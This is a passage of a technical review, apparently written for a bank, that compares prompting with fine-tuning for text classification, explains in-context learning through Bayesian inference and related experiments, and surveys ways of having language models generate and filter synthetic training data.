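*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measured how many labels a fine-tuned small model needs to beat a prompted general one on eight text classification tasks, the kind of task the bank has. It compared fine-tuned smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa with six general models, including GPT-4o mini. The paper reports that about 100 labels are enough on average, but the number varied widely between tasks. To beat zero-shot prompting, fine-tuning needed 30 to 40 labels on four tasks with between 4 and 14 categories, 350 on three tasks with two categories, and 4,250 on BoolQ. To beat prompts with examples, it needed between 50 and 9,000 labels.

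These are averages over repeated runs, but a developer trains only once or twice. Pecher and colleagues therefore also worked out how many labels fine-tuning needs before a somewhat unlucky fine-tuned model (one standard deviation below its average) beats a somewhat lucky prompted one. This typically doubled or tripled the number of labels needed. On three tasks, fine-tuning never beat prompts with examples by this stricter measure, even with the full training set.

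The general models in that study are now old. In October 2026, *Typed Decision Models* repeated the comparison using Jev, a commercial model released the month before. Jev takes a list of options with short descriptions and returns a probability for each, rather than writing text. It needs no labelled examples. The researchers compared it with DeBERTa-v3-large, a successor to BERT, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model to which they attached a small trainable add-on. They fine-tuned both on growing sets of labels. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every category equally, however rare. The last two columns show the training-set sizes between which the fine-tuned model became clearly better than Jev.

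| Task | Categories | Jev, no labels | DeBERTa overtakes | Qwen3.5-4B overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.51 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 0.75 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 0.92 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 0.91 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a general assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.98 | not with all 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

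Both studies used TREC. In 2024, fine-tuning needed 30 labels to beat the best zero-shot prompt on it. DeBERTa needed roughly 765 for its average score to match Jev's, even though DeBERTa-v3-large is a stronger model than the ones Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned. The prompts also differ, and TREC's questions are public, so Jev may have seen them in training. The most likely reason for the increase is still that zero-shot models have improved, so fine-tuning needs more labels to match them. *Typed Decision Models* did not test the leading general models, which might take even more labels to match.

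The studies seem to disagree about whether tasks with more categories need more labels. Pecher and colleagues found that they need fewer, but in the table above they need more. The pattern in the table probably reflects how good Jev already is at each task, since it has a lot of room for improvement on hate speech and almost none on CLINC150. More categories also mean fewer examples of each, so 2,500 labels give about 17 per category on CLINC150 and 833 on the three-way tasks.

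The last column is perhaps the most useful for the bank. With 100 labels on CLINC150, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev and Qwen3.5-4B was less than 3 points behind. Qwen can use the category names from the start, whereas DeBERTa has to learn each category from labelled examples, and 50 of the 150 categories had none. A better pre-trained model saves labels even when the developer then fine-tunes it. The bank's 77-way task will probably be harder than the two request tasks, though, because the models in those tasks chose among about 20 options that always included the right one.

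### Facts that the model has to reason from

Sorting messages requires a model to copy a pattern. If the bank instead wants the model to learn facts and draw conclusions from them, the number of examples may matter less than whether they go in the prompt or the training data.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or by putting the training set in the prompt. They invented the facts so that the model couldn't have learned them in pre-training. One set describes made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences gave the name first and the description second, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model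 was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, because it always preferred names that had come second in other training sentences.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. Prompting still did better at reversing nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In a larger body of connected facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than guessing on reversals, probably because other sentences supported the same conclusion. When the only training fact about a category was the larger group it belonged to, neither method did well.

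Lampinen and colleagues mostly repaired the fine-tuned model by asking a language model to write out what followed from the training sentences, including the reversals, and adding these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat the prompt. The added sentences contain no new information, because they only state outright what the original sentences implied.

The experiment covers only one model, now two generations old, and uses mostly nonsense words, which can confuse a model when the prompt is long. For the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues also put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. Still, if the bank wants a model to answer questions about a new account, putting the terms in the prompt is probably safer than fine-tuning on them without rewriting them.

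### Which tasks still gain from more examples

Labelled examples help on some tasks because the categories follow a rule that the model can't guess. On hate speech, for example, Jev scored 0.51 and the fully trained DeBERTa 0.70, and Jev was often confident when it was wrong. Financial sentiment also follows such a rule, since the people who labelled it judged the news from an investor's point of view. The bank's rule that a question can be a complaint is another example.

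Political scientists have similar trouble with databases of violent events, which use their own definitions. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared models on 2,000 such events. The best commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 65.9% correctly from an instruction alone, while the weakest of three fine-tuned models classified 72.9% correctly. Examples in the prompt would probably have narrowed the gap, according to the paper.

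Labelled examples also help with procedures that a model can't already carry out, and fine-tuning on them can succeed where prompting fails. Bornschein and colleagues gave models strings of 20 zeros and ones and asked them to mark, digit by digit, whether a running count was even or odd. The 27-billion-weight Gemma model got under 2% of the strings right with 300 examples in its prompt, but got all of them right after fine-tuning on about 100.

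In translation, by contrast, when Bornschein and colleagues gave the same model more sentence pairs in English and Kurdish, its translations into Kurdish hardly improved, and fine-tuning made its translations into English slightly worse. They suspect that the model relies on what it learned in pre-training and that a few hundred sentences are too few to add much. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model is already as good as it will get or that the experiment stopped long before the data began to help.

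The bank can draw its own short learning curve. If it has 400 labelled messages, it can fine-tune a model on 100, 200 and all 400, and score each version on the test set. If the model trained on 400 is clearly better than the one trained on 200, more labels will probably help. If all three score the same, the bank would do better to read the errors than to order another thousand labels.

### Cost and speed

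A bank may want to fine-tune a small model even if prompting is just as accurate, because examples in the prompt add to the cost of every message. Storing the results of processing the examples avoids repeating that work for each message, but takes up memory. Liu and colleagues calculate that for GPT-3, with 32 examples of 512 tokens each, the stored results would fill 144 gigabytes.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 with a fine-tuned model based on RoBERTa at sorting Walmart survey comments into 16 categories. The fine-tuned model needed thousands of labels, but it was more accurate, with an F1 score of 96% against 83%. It was also faster, processing 10,000 comments in 12 minutes on one modest graphics processor, while GPT-3.5 took six hours. Putting 20 comments in each prompt cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 70%. A combination of the two models scored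 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of GPT-3.5 alone.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer services are faster. In *Typed Decision Models*, Jev answered some 16,000 queries in about two hours, or about an hour and a quarter per 10,000. Speed matters little for a few hundred messages a day. But at the speeds Mathur and colleagues measured, sorting an archive of five million messages would take the bank about four days with the small model and four months with GPT-3.5.

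## Theory and probing experiments: why a few examples can be enough, and what they cannot supply

Ten or twenty examples can't teach a network from scratch what a complaint is. When a prompt that short works as well as hundreds of labels, the weights must already contain most of what the task requires, and the examples must supply only the smaller part.

### Picking out a task the model already knows

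In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) begin with the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict its words well only if it recognizes early that the text is a biography. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then stops at "Marie Curie was", leads the model to make the same inference, and "Polish" becomes the likely next word. The examples show which of many familiar patterns applies, but they don't teach the model anyone's nationality.

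Xie and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each task starts with a probability from pre-training, called the prior. The examples turn it into a revised probability, the posterior, and the model's answer is an average over the tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

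If the examples are independent of one another once the task is fixed, as Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) assume in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, the posterior is simple to work out:

p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(task) × p(example 1 | task) × … × p(example n | task)

Suppose the bank writes a prompt with no instruction, and three rules could explain its labels. Under the form rule, a message is a "question" if it is grammatically a question and a "complaint" otherwise. Under the mood rule, which is the one the bank wants, it is a "complaint" if the customer is unhappy. Under the money rule, it is a "complaint" if it mentions a charge. Let the priors be 70%, 25% and 5%. Suppose also that a label follows its rule 90% of the time, and that the messages themselves are equally likely under all three. The bank gives four examples:

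1. "Why have you charged me twice?" (complaint)
2. "Why was my card declined again?" (complaint)
3. "What do you charge for transfers abroad?" (question)
4. "When will someone finally ring me back?" (complaint)

The first label has a probability of 0.1 under the form rule and 0.9 under the other two. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.07, 0.225 and 0.045, which sum to 0.34, so the mood rule's posterior is 0.225 / 0.34, or 66%. The last column below shows the probability that the model labels a new message, "Why is the app down again?", as a complaint.

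| Examples in the prompt | Form rule | Mood rule | Money rule | "Complaint" for the new message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| One | 21% | 66% | 13% | 63% |
| Two | 3% | 95% | 2% | 86% |
| Four | 0.4% | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 90% |

Each example on which the form and mood rules disagree multiplies the odds in favour of the mood rule by nine, so a few can be enough. Seven such examples would take the mood rule from a million to one against to almost five to one in favour. The third example is a plain question, which both rules label the same way, so it doesn't help to choose between them. If the bank can label only a few messages, it should probably choose borderline ones.

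If a rule has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples in the prompt can raise that probability. Xie and colleagues tested this by training small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, each following one of five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but the examples didn't help when the prompts followed patterns that weren't in the training documents.

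Tong and colleagues distinguish an unfamiliar task from an unfamiliar instruction. Someone who writes Indian English may ask a model to "revert" to a customer, meaning "reply", though the word mostly means "undo" in the model's training text. In their theory, one odd instruction creates a fixed disadvantage, and the evidence from the examples grows until it outweighs that disadvantage. If every example has its own odd wording, the disadvantage can grow too. For a task with zero prior, they suggest splitting it into steps that the model does know.

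### Do real models update like this?

A coin is a good test because the right answer is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every open model they tested started out favouring heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on the models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Including three flips in the prompt improved the estimates a lot, though even 100 didn't correct them completely. The models also gave recent flips more weight than old ones, although order makes no difference in the formula above.

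*BayesBench* (2026) ran a similar test over 100 flips. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. So the Bayesian account seems roughly right about the direction in which examples shift a model's predictions, but unreliable about the size of the shift. The bank would need to check a model's 90% against labelled messages before treating it as a nine-in-ten chance.

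Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that the Bayesian account is wrong in a more basic way. Liu gave six open models, all with 8 billion weights or fewer, eight descriptions of cats labelled "cat" and then a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels. On its own, this result fits the Bayesian account, because "always answer cat" explains the examples perfectly. Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that varied nonsense should count as no evidence, but this is debatable, because "answer with one of these words" is also a possible task and fits the examples better than "name the animal" does.

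Whoever is right, a small model may never use a category that is missing from its examples, which matters if the bank puts 50 random messages in a prompt for 77 categories. Instruction tuning helped with this in one model with 3 billion weights, but only when the prompt used the chat format.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

If examples only pick out a known task, their labels shouldn't need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same label set, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six models, each in two ways, but ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets. Scores fell by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

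Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the label names with random English words, the scores of models that predict the label directly fell by 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. A model seems to recognise a familiar task mostly from the names of the categories and the kind of text.

There are exceptions to the averages. On financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points, perhaps because the labels reflect an investor's point of view. Labels that were always wrong lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 10 points across the classification tasks.

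Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities more cleanly on 16 classification datasets. To measure task recognition, they used random labels, as Min and colleagues had. To measure task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers that changed from prompt to prompt. "Positive" might be 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next, so a model could learn what each number meant only from the examples.

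Recognition hardly depended on model size, but learning did. With eight randomly labeled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million weights) scored about 10 points above guessing, and neither a bigger model nor more examples raised that score much. When the labels were numbers, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to match its score with ordinary labels.

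Matching a number to a familiar category is still an easy kind of learning. The large models could already tell good reviews from bad ones and only had to work out which kind was labeled 0. Pan and colleagues concede that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that small models ignored the flip and large ones could follow it. Later studies of small models disagree with each other. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar gave Llama 3.1 8B eight flipped examples, and about 52% of its answers on film reviews followed the flipped labels. The paper concludes that models of up to 12 billion weights can't learn flipped labels from a few examples. But without examples the model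 was right over 90% of the time, so the eight flipped examples had already changed many of its answers, and the experiment didn't test more than eight. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights could learn flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. The difference may come from the tasks, since "positive" is an unusually familiar label for a good review.

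These tests mostly used models that are now small or old. The newest evidence is GPT-6.1 Terra's success on the artificial network of fruit names. Recognition does not easily explain that success, so the strongest models can probably learn some new rules from a prompt.

### Why fine-tuning needs fewer examples too

Fine-tuning a model with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples ought to go badly, because so many weights could fit the examples in countless ways that fail on new messages. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation. They froze the pre-trained weights and gave the training program a small set of dials. Each dial shifts the whole set of weights at once, in a direction fixed at random beforehand:

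new weights = pre-trained weights + P × dials

Here P is the fixed table of random directions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable parameters to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to judge whether two questions do. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily for all six, although pre-training never used any of them.

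They connect this to the number of examples through a bound on the error rate:

error on new examples ≤ error on the training set + a constant × √(d / m)

Here d is the number of dials and m is the number of training examples. To keep the last term the same, m has to grow in proportion to d. On the sentence task, RoBERTa-large needs about an eighth as many dials as BERT-Base, so it needs about an eighth as many examples for the same guarantee.

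This explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The bound holds only for models trained with dials, and Aghajanyan and colleagues had no proof that ordinary fine-tuning works the same way. The 90% threshold is also generous, because if full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy on a two-way task, 81% counts as success.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Training only 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and the training program rewards correct answers. Fine-tuning on written solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. The training set still had 8,523 problems, so training few numbers doesn't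 always mean using few examples.

### What pre-training leaves out

If examples mostly select and adjust what a model learned in pre-training, they help least when the pre-training text lacked what the task needs. A model that generates training data has the same limits, so the bank can't expect it to supply what is missing unprompted.

If the bank launches an account next week, no pre-trained model will contain its interest rate, and fine-tuning is a poor way to add it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted thousands of factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S ever answered them correctly over many tries. They fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had memorised a training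 set made up entirely of unknown facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had previously answered reliably, compared with 95.5% after equally long training on a natural mixture. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

Later work has studied why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate and how to reduce the effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that the overall share of new facts matters less than whether one whole type of fact is new, and that training on some known facts again near the end repairs much of the damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reduces the damage by penalising the model when its outputs drift from those it gave before fine-tuning. Models can also misapply facts that are in the prompt. *CL-bench*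 (2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from a supplied text and use it. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of its 1,899 tasks, though newer models would probably do better.

The bank has to supply its labelling convention that a question can be a complaint, either as an instruction or through examples. This is probably the easiest gap to fill, since the experiment with number labels suggests that a large model can learn an arbitrary convention from about 16 examples if it already distinguishes the categories. The gains were smaller when Pan and colleagues used sentence-inference tasks, where the categories are harder to tell apart.

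**The real mix of inputs.** A model may be able to recognise a fraud report without any information about how many the bank receives. Suppose a certain phrase is ten times as common in fraud reports as in other messages. If one message in a thousand reports a fraud, a message with that phrase has about a 1% chance of being a fraud report. If one in twenty does, the chance is about 34%. The coin experiments, the nearest direct evidence, suggest that stating the rate in the prompt may not be enough, at least for models without instruction tuning. The bank can estimate the rate by labelling a random sample of its messages, but the borderline messages it would choose for a prompt would give the wrong rate.

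A rule may contradict a word's usual meaning, as it would if the bank had an old internal code in which "enquiry" meant a formal complaint. The examples would then have to overcome the model's prior as well as identify the rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Bornschein and colleagues tried a task in which the model had to answer "No" when a series of steps led back to the start and "Yes" when it didn't. Prompting did very badly and fine-tuning did much better. The bank could more simply call the category "complaint" in the prompt and change the name back afterwards.

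## How a language model is made to write training data

Most of the work in generating training data is choosing the prompt and discarding incorrect outputs. Classification is the simplest case because the label is chosen before the model generates the text.

### A prompt for each label

Suppose the bank has no labelled messages. In *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers without labelled examples, using a method called SuperGen. Their generator was CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and their student was COCO-LM, a relative of BERT with 367 million. CTRL had no instruction tuning, so a plain request would not work, and each prompt had to be the beginning of a text that would naturally continue as the kind of example they wanted.

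One test was SST-2, in which a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. CTRL was given the prompt "Rating: 5.0" for a positive review or "Rating: 1.0" for a negative one, followed by an opening such as "The film". It wrote the rest (for example, "was a total waste of time"), and the text went into the training set with the label that matched its prompt.

MNLI needs pairs of sentences. Meng and colleagues took the first sentence from Wikipedia and had CTRL write the second. In one example, the first sentence is about a station that was due to open in mid-2020:

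| Label | Prompt | What CTRL added |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first | [sentence]. In other words, | The station was to open in 2020 |
| Neither follows nor contradicts | [sentence]. Furthermore, | A new bus terminal is expected |
| Contradicts the first | There is a rumor that [sentence]. However, the truth is: | Construction started in 2017 |

For the reviews, the program picked each word at random from CTRL's ten most likely words, at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At 0.2, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two words become 88% and 12%. For the sentence pairs, the program always picked the most likely word, so the variety came from the Wikipedia sentences.

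Meng and colleagues generated 25,000 texts for each label in these two tasks and kept 6,000 per task. They ranked the texts by average log probability:

score = (1/n) × sum over the n words of log p(word | prompt and earlier words)

A text of six words, each with a probability of 0.5, scores −0.69. A text of three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 scores −1.07. The shorter text is more probable overall (0.04 against 0.016), but dividing by n keeps short texts from scoring higher just because they are short.

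The score measures how naturally a text follows its prompt, which is only an indirect sign that the label is right. Still, picking the 6,000 texts at random instead of by score cut accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7% on MNLI, but only from 92.8% to 91.3% on SST-2.

Some wrong labels get through anyway. In one pair, the first sentence listed the cast of a play, and after "In other words" CTRL added that many of them were not in the original Broadway cast. That doesn't follow from the list, but the pair was labelled as if it did. To reduce the effect of such errors, Meng and colleagues used label smoothing, spreading 15% of the target probability evenly over all the labels. On SST-2, which has two labels, the student was therefore trained towards 92.5% on the given label instead of 100%. They also kept a running average of the student's predictions and dropped any text whose label got less than 80%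 in that average.

The table gives percentages of correct answers:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL itself, prompted to classify | 72.5 | 38.5 |
| Student trained on CTRL's texts, no human labels | 92.8 | 72.3 |
| Best few-shot method on average, 32 human examples per label | 93.0 | 70.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the full human training set | 95.0 | 89.8 |

CTRL was barely better than guessing on MNLI, yet a student trained on its texts got 72.3%. Meng and colleagues think this is because continuing a sentence after "In other words" is close to what a model does in pre-training, while answering a question about two sentences with a single word is not. (The next section asks how many human labels such texts are worth, and includes a direct comparison from a similar method, ZeroGen.)

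The method did worst on CoLA, where a model must spot ungrammatical sentences. It scored 32.7 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 62.6 for training on the full human data, probably because the generator's training data contained few such sentences. On MNLI, the generated texts helped a student that already had 32 to 64 human examples per label, made no difference at 128, and hurt at 256.

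### Inventing the tasks as well

Instruction tuning requires thousands of different tasks, so here the generator has to invent the tasks too. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, had GPT-3 do this and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result, which made it both generator and student. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and then repeated four steps:

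1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. It lists them as tasks 1 to 8 and lets GPT-3 continue from task 9.
2. A second prompt, with 31 examples, has GPT-3 decide whether each new task is a classification task.
3. GPT-3 writes examples of the task. Normally it writes the input and then the output, but for classification it writes the label first and then an input to match.
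4. The program deletes faulty or repetitive items and adds the rest to the pool.

The two generated instructions in each prompt are included for variety. Writing the label first solves a problem that the bank would also have. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, most inputs fitted the same label. For the task of finding grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.

Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L to catch repetition. It finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and compares the length of that series with the lengths of the texts. "Write a polite reply to this complaint" and "Write a short reply to this complaint" have seven words each and share six, so their similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. A new instruction entered the pool only if its similarity to every existing one was below 0.7, so the second would be rejected if the first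 were already there. They also removed tasks that involved images, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input.

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600, or 0.7 cents an example. One of the researchers read 200 random examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and only 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

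Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on 119 tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark, giving it an instruction and no examples for each task. They scored its answers out of 100 by their ROUGE-L similarity to reference answers.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 6.8 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on the human-made tasks used for T0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on its own generated data | 39.9 |
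| InstructGPT, OpenAI's version fine-tuned with human data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on the benchmark's own human-written training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on its generated data and the benchmark's training tasks | 51.6 |

The benchmark's training tasks have the same style and format as its test tasks, which helps explain their lead. On 252 new instructions of the sort ordinary users might give, the model trained on generated data beat GPT-3 trained on either human-written collection by a wide margin. Its share of acceptable answers was 5 points below InstructGPT's.

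### Why wrong answers still helped

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a training set in which four outputs in ten were wrong raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9. This was possible mostly because of how GPT-3 failed before fine-tuning. It usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. The score of 6.8 is a poor measure of GPT-3's knowledge, since T5, a model with 11 billion weights and no instruction tuning either, scored 25.7. An incorrect answer of the right kind and length can still teach a model to answer the question and then stop. Wang and colleagues found that most of the faulty examples were in the correct format or partly correct.

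This fits the earlier finding of Min and colleagues that random labels in a prompt did little harm, because the examples mainly showed which task to do. It also fits the learning curve, which levelled off on the benchmark after a few hundred instructions. That is probably too few to teach GPT-3 many facts but enough to teach it a way of responding. On the users' instructions, the curve kept rising until about 16,000.

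The errors still made the trained model worse. When Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, GPT-3 trained on the new outputs scored 10 points higher in the human ratings.

Errors would probably do more harm to the bank's complaint classifier, because its output is a single word and the label is nearly all the student has to learn. If 40% of the labels were wrong in a consistent direction, the student would probably learn the mistake.

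### Starting from text that people wrote

One way to reduce errors in the output is to have the model write the instruction instead. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, borrowed this idea from machine translation, where researchers have a model produce the source sentence for a target-language sentence that a person wrote. The bank could have a model write the customer question that each paragraph of its help pages answers.

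Li and colleagues started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instruction and answer. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open model, on these pairs to produce an instruction from an answer, then ran it on 502,000 passages from web pages. Many passages were poor answers to any instruction, and many of the generated instructions didn't fit their passages. So they fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 pairs to answer instructions, and had it rate every new pair out of 5. They trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate everything again, and ended with 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

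Training on all 502,000 pairs did not make the model better at following instructions, but training on the selected pairs did, and performance was still rising at 40,000 selected pairs. The selected pairs did not beat the human seed examples, but training on both together worked much better than training on either alone.

The largest LLaMA model, trained on both, gave a better answer than an OpenAI model from 2022 on 83.7% of test prompts, as judged by GPT-4. The same model did so on 62.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen human examples, and on 71.8% after training on 9,000. With a newer base model the method reached 87.9%, still below the 92.7% for Meta's own chat version, which was trained with 1.4 million human annotations.

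In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used real questions as well as real answers. They collected about 18 million questions and requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and replaced the specifics with blanks, as in "Give me a summary of [topic]". A search program matched these templates to web documents that might contain an answer. A small model then filled in the blanks and picked out the answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be the document's own words. To save computation, the model wrote only the first and last few words of each excerpt, and an ordinary program copied the rest from the document.

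The result was more than a billion pairs, enough for pre-training. Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. The model trained on the pairs answered 33.0% of a mixed set of benchmark questions correctly, and the one trained on the original documents answered 24.0%. Part of the gain presumably comes from practice with the test's question-and-answer format, but models trained on the output of other methods that turn documents into questions scored at most 27.1%.

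Developers can also take only the subject from a source text and have the model write the rest. For the Romanian models in *Neurograf v1* (2026), the developers extracted short topic descriptions from Romanian web pages and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write both the user's request and the answer. This keeps the subjects Romanian, which translated English data often fail to do, but the facts come from the generator. The bank could use its archive in this way to invent complaints, but it would be unwise to generate replies that quote a fee, because the fee would come from the model.

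### A stronger model as the teacher

GPT-3 was its own teacher in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, and so was LLaMA in those of Li and colleagues. A developer with access to a stronger model will usually do better to have it write the answers, a practice known as distillation. The 10-point gain from InstructGPT's rewritten outputs is one example. Li and colleagues provide another by fitting a curve for each of several training sets:

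win rate = α × log(number of examples) + constant

A larger α means that more examples bring a larger gain. For Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from ChatGPT, α was 1.99. It was 5.40 for a version with answers from GPT-4 and 4.43 for human-written examples from the Open Assistant project.

People can also do part of the teacher's work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project called WANLI, in which a model proposed difficult sentence pairs like those in MNLI, and people discarded the bad ones and relabelled the rest. This keeps the human judgement and saves the cost of having people write the sentences. It would suit the bank if its staff have time to read messages but not to write them.

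### Variety and difficulty

A generator given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write the same few things. One remedy is to give it a different persona each time, such as a retired teacher in a small town. Earlier developers derived personas from web pages. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes personas for NVIDIA's data tools that follow census statistics, so that ages, regions and occupations occur in realistic proportions. NTT DATA used the Japanese personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and fine-tuning on them raised a model's accuracy on questions from 15.3% to 79.3%. Because the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, it doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

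More variety doesn't always help. *SPARQ* (2025) used a 9-billion-weight model to write mathematics problems and labelled each problem with the skills it required. When the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, a more varied training set did no better than a randomly chosen set of the same size.

Difficulty is harder to control. The usual measure is how often a model fails, though in *ScaleDiff* (2025) the researchers point out that a problem which is hard for one model may be easy for another. In *S³-R1* (2026), researchers had their model answer each question five times and calculated:

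solvability = average score − variance of the scores

If the five scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.4 and the variance 0.3, so the solvability is 0.1. A question that scores 0.4 every time has a solvability of 0.4. Subtracting the variance lowers the solvability of questions that the model only sometimes gets right. The researchers took the 10,000 questions with the lowest solvability as starting points and generated new ones of intermediate difficulty. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the generator instead writes an easier, related problem for each one the model hasn't solved yet, and the proof-checking program Lean verifies the solutions.

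Instructions can also rule out easy questions. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent writes questions from computer science papers under a rule against "Explain why X works", because weak models already score about 74% on questions like that. Prompting with hard examples has limits, though. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), problems written from hard seed problems were often the same problem with changed details, and training on them gave no clear gain over training on the seeds alone. Filtering the problems afterwards could adjust their difficulty but left less than one usable problem per seed.

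### Rejecting bad samples

A checker is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects generated data. Rules like the ROUGE-L limit take little compute but don't measure whether an answer is right, so many developers now use a model as the checker. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that this brings the checking model's own biases into the data.

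Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested how far a model can check its own solutions. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tens of thousands of questions without answers and had it write up to eight solutions to each. The same model then checked each solution in three ways. It tried to reconstruct the question from the solution and compared the result with the original question, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the answer was correct. A solution had to pass every check five times out of five.

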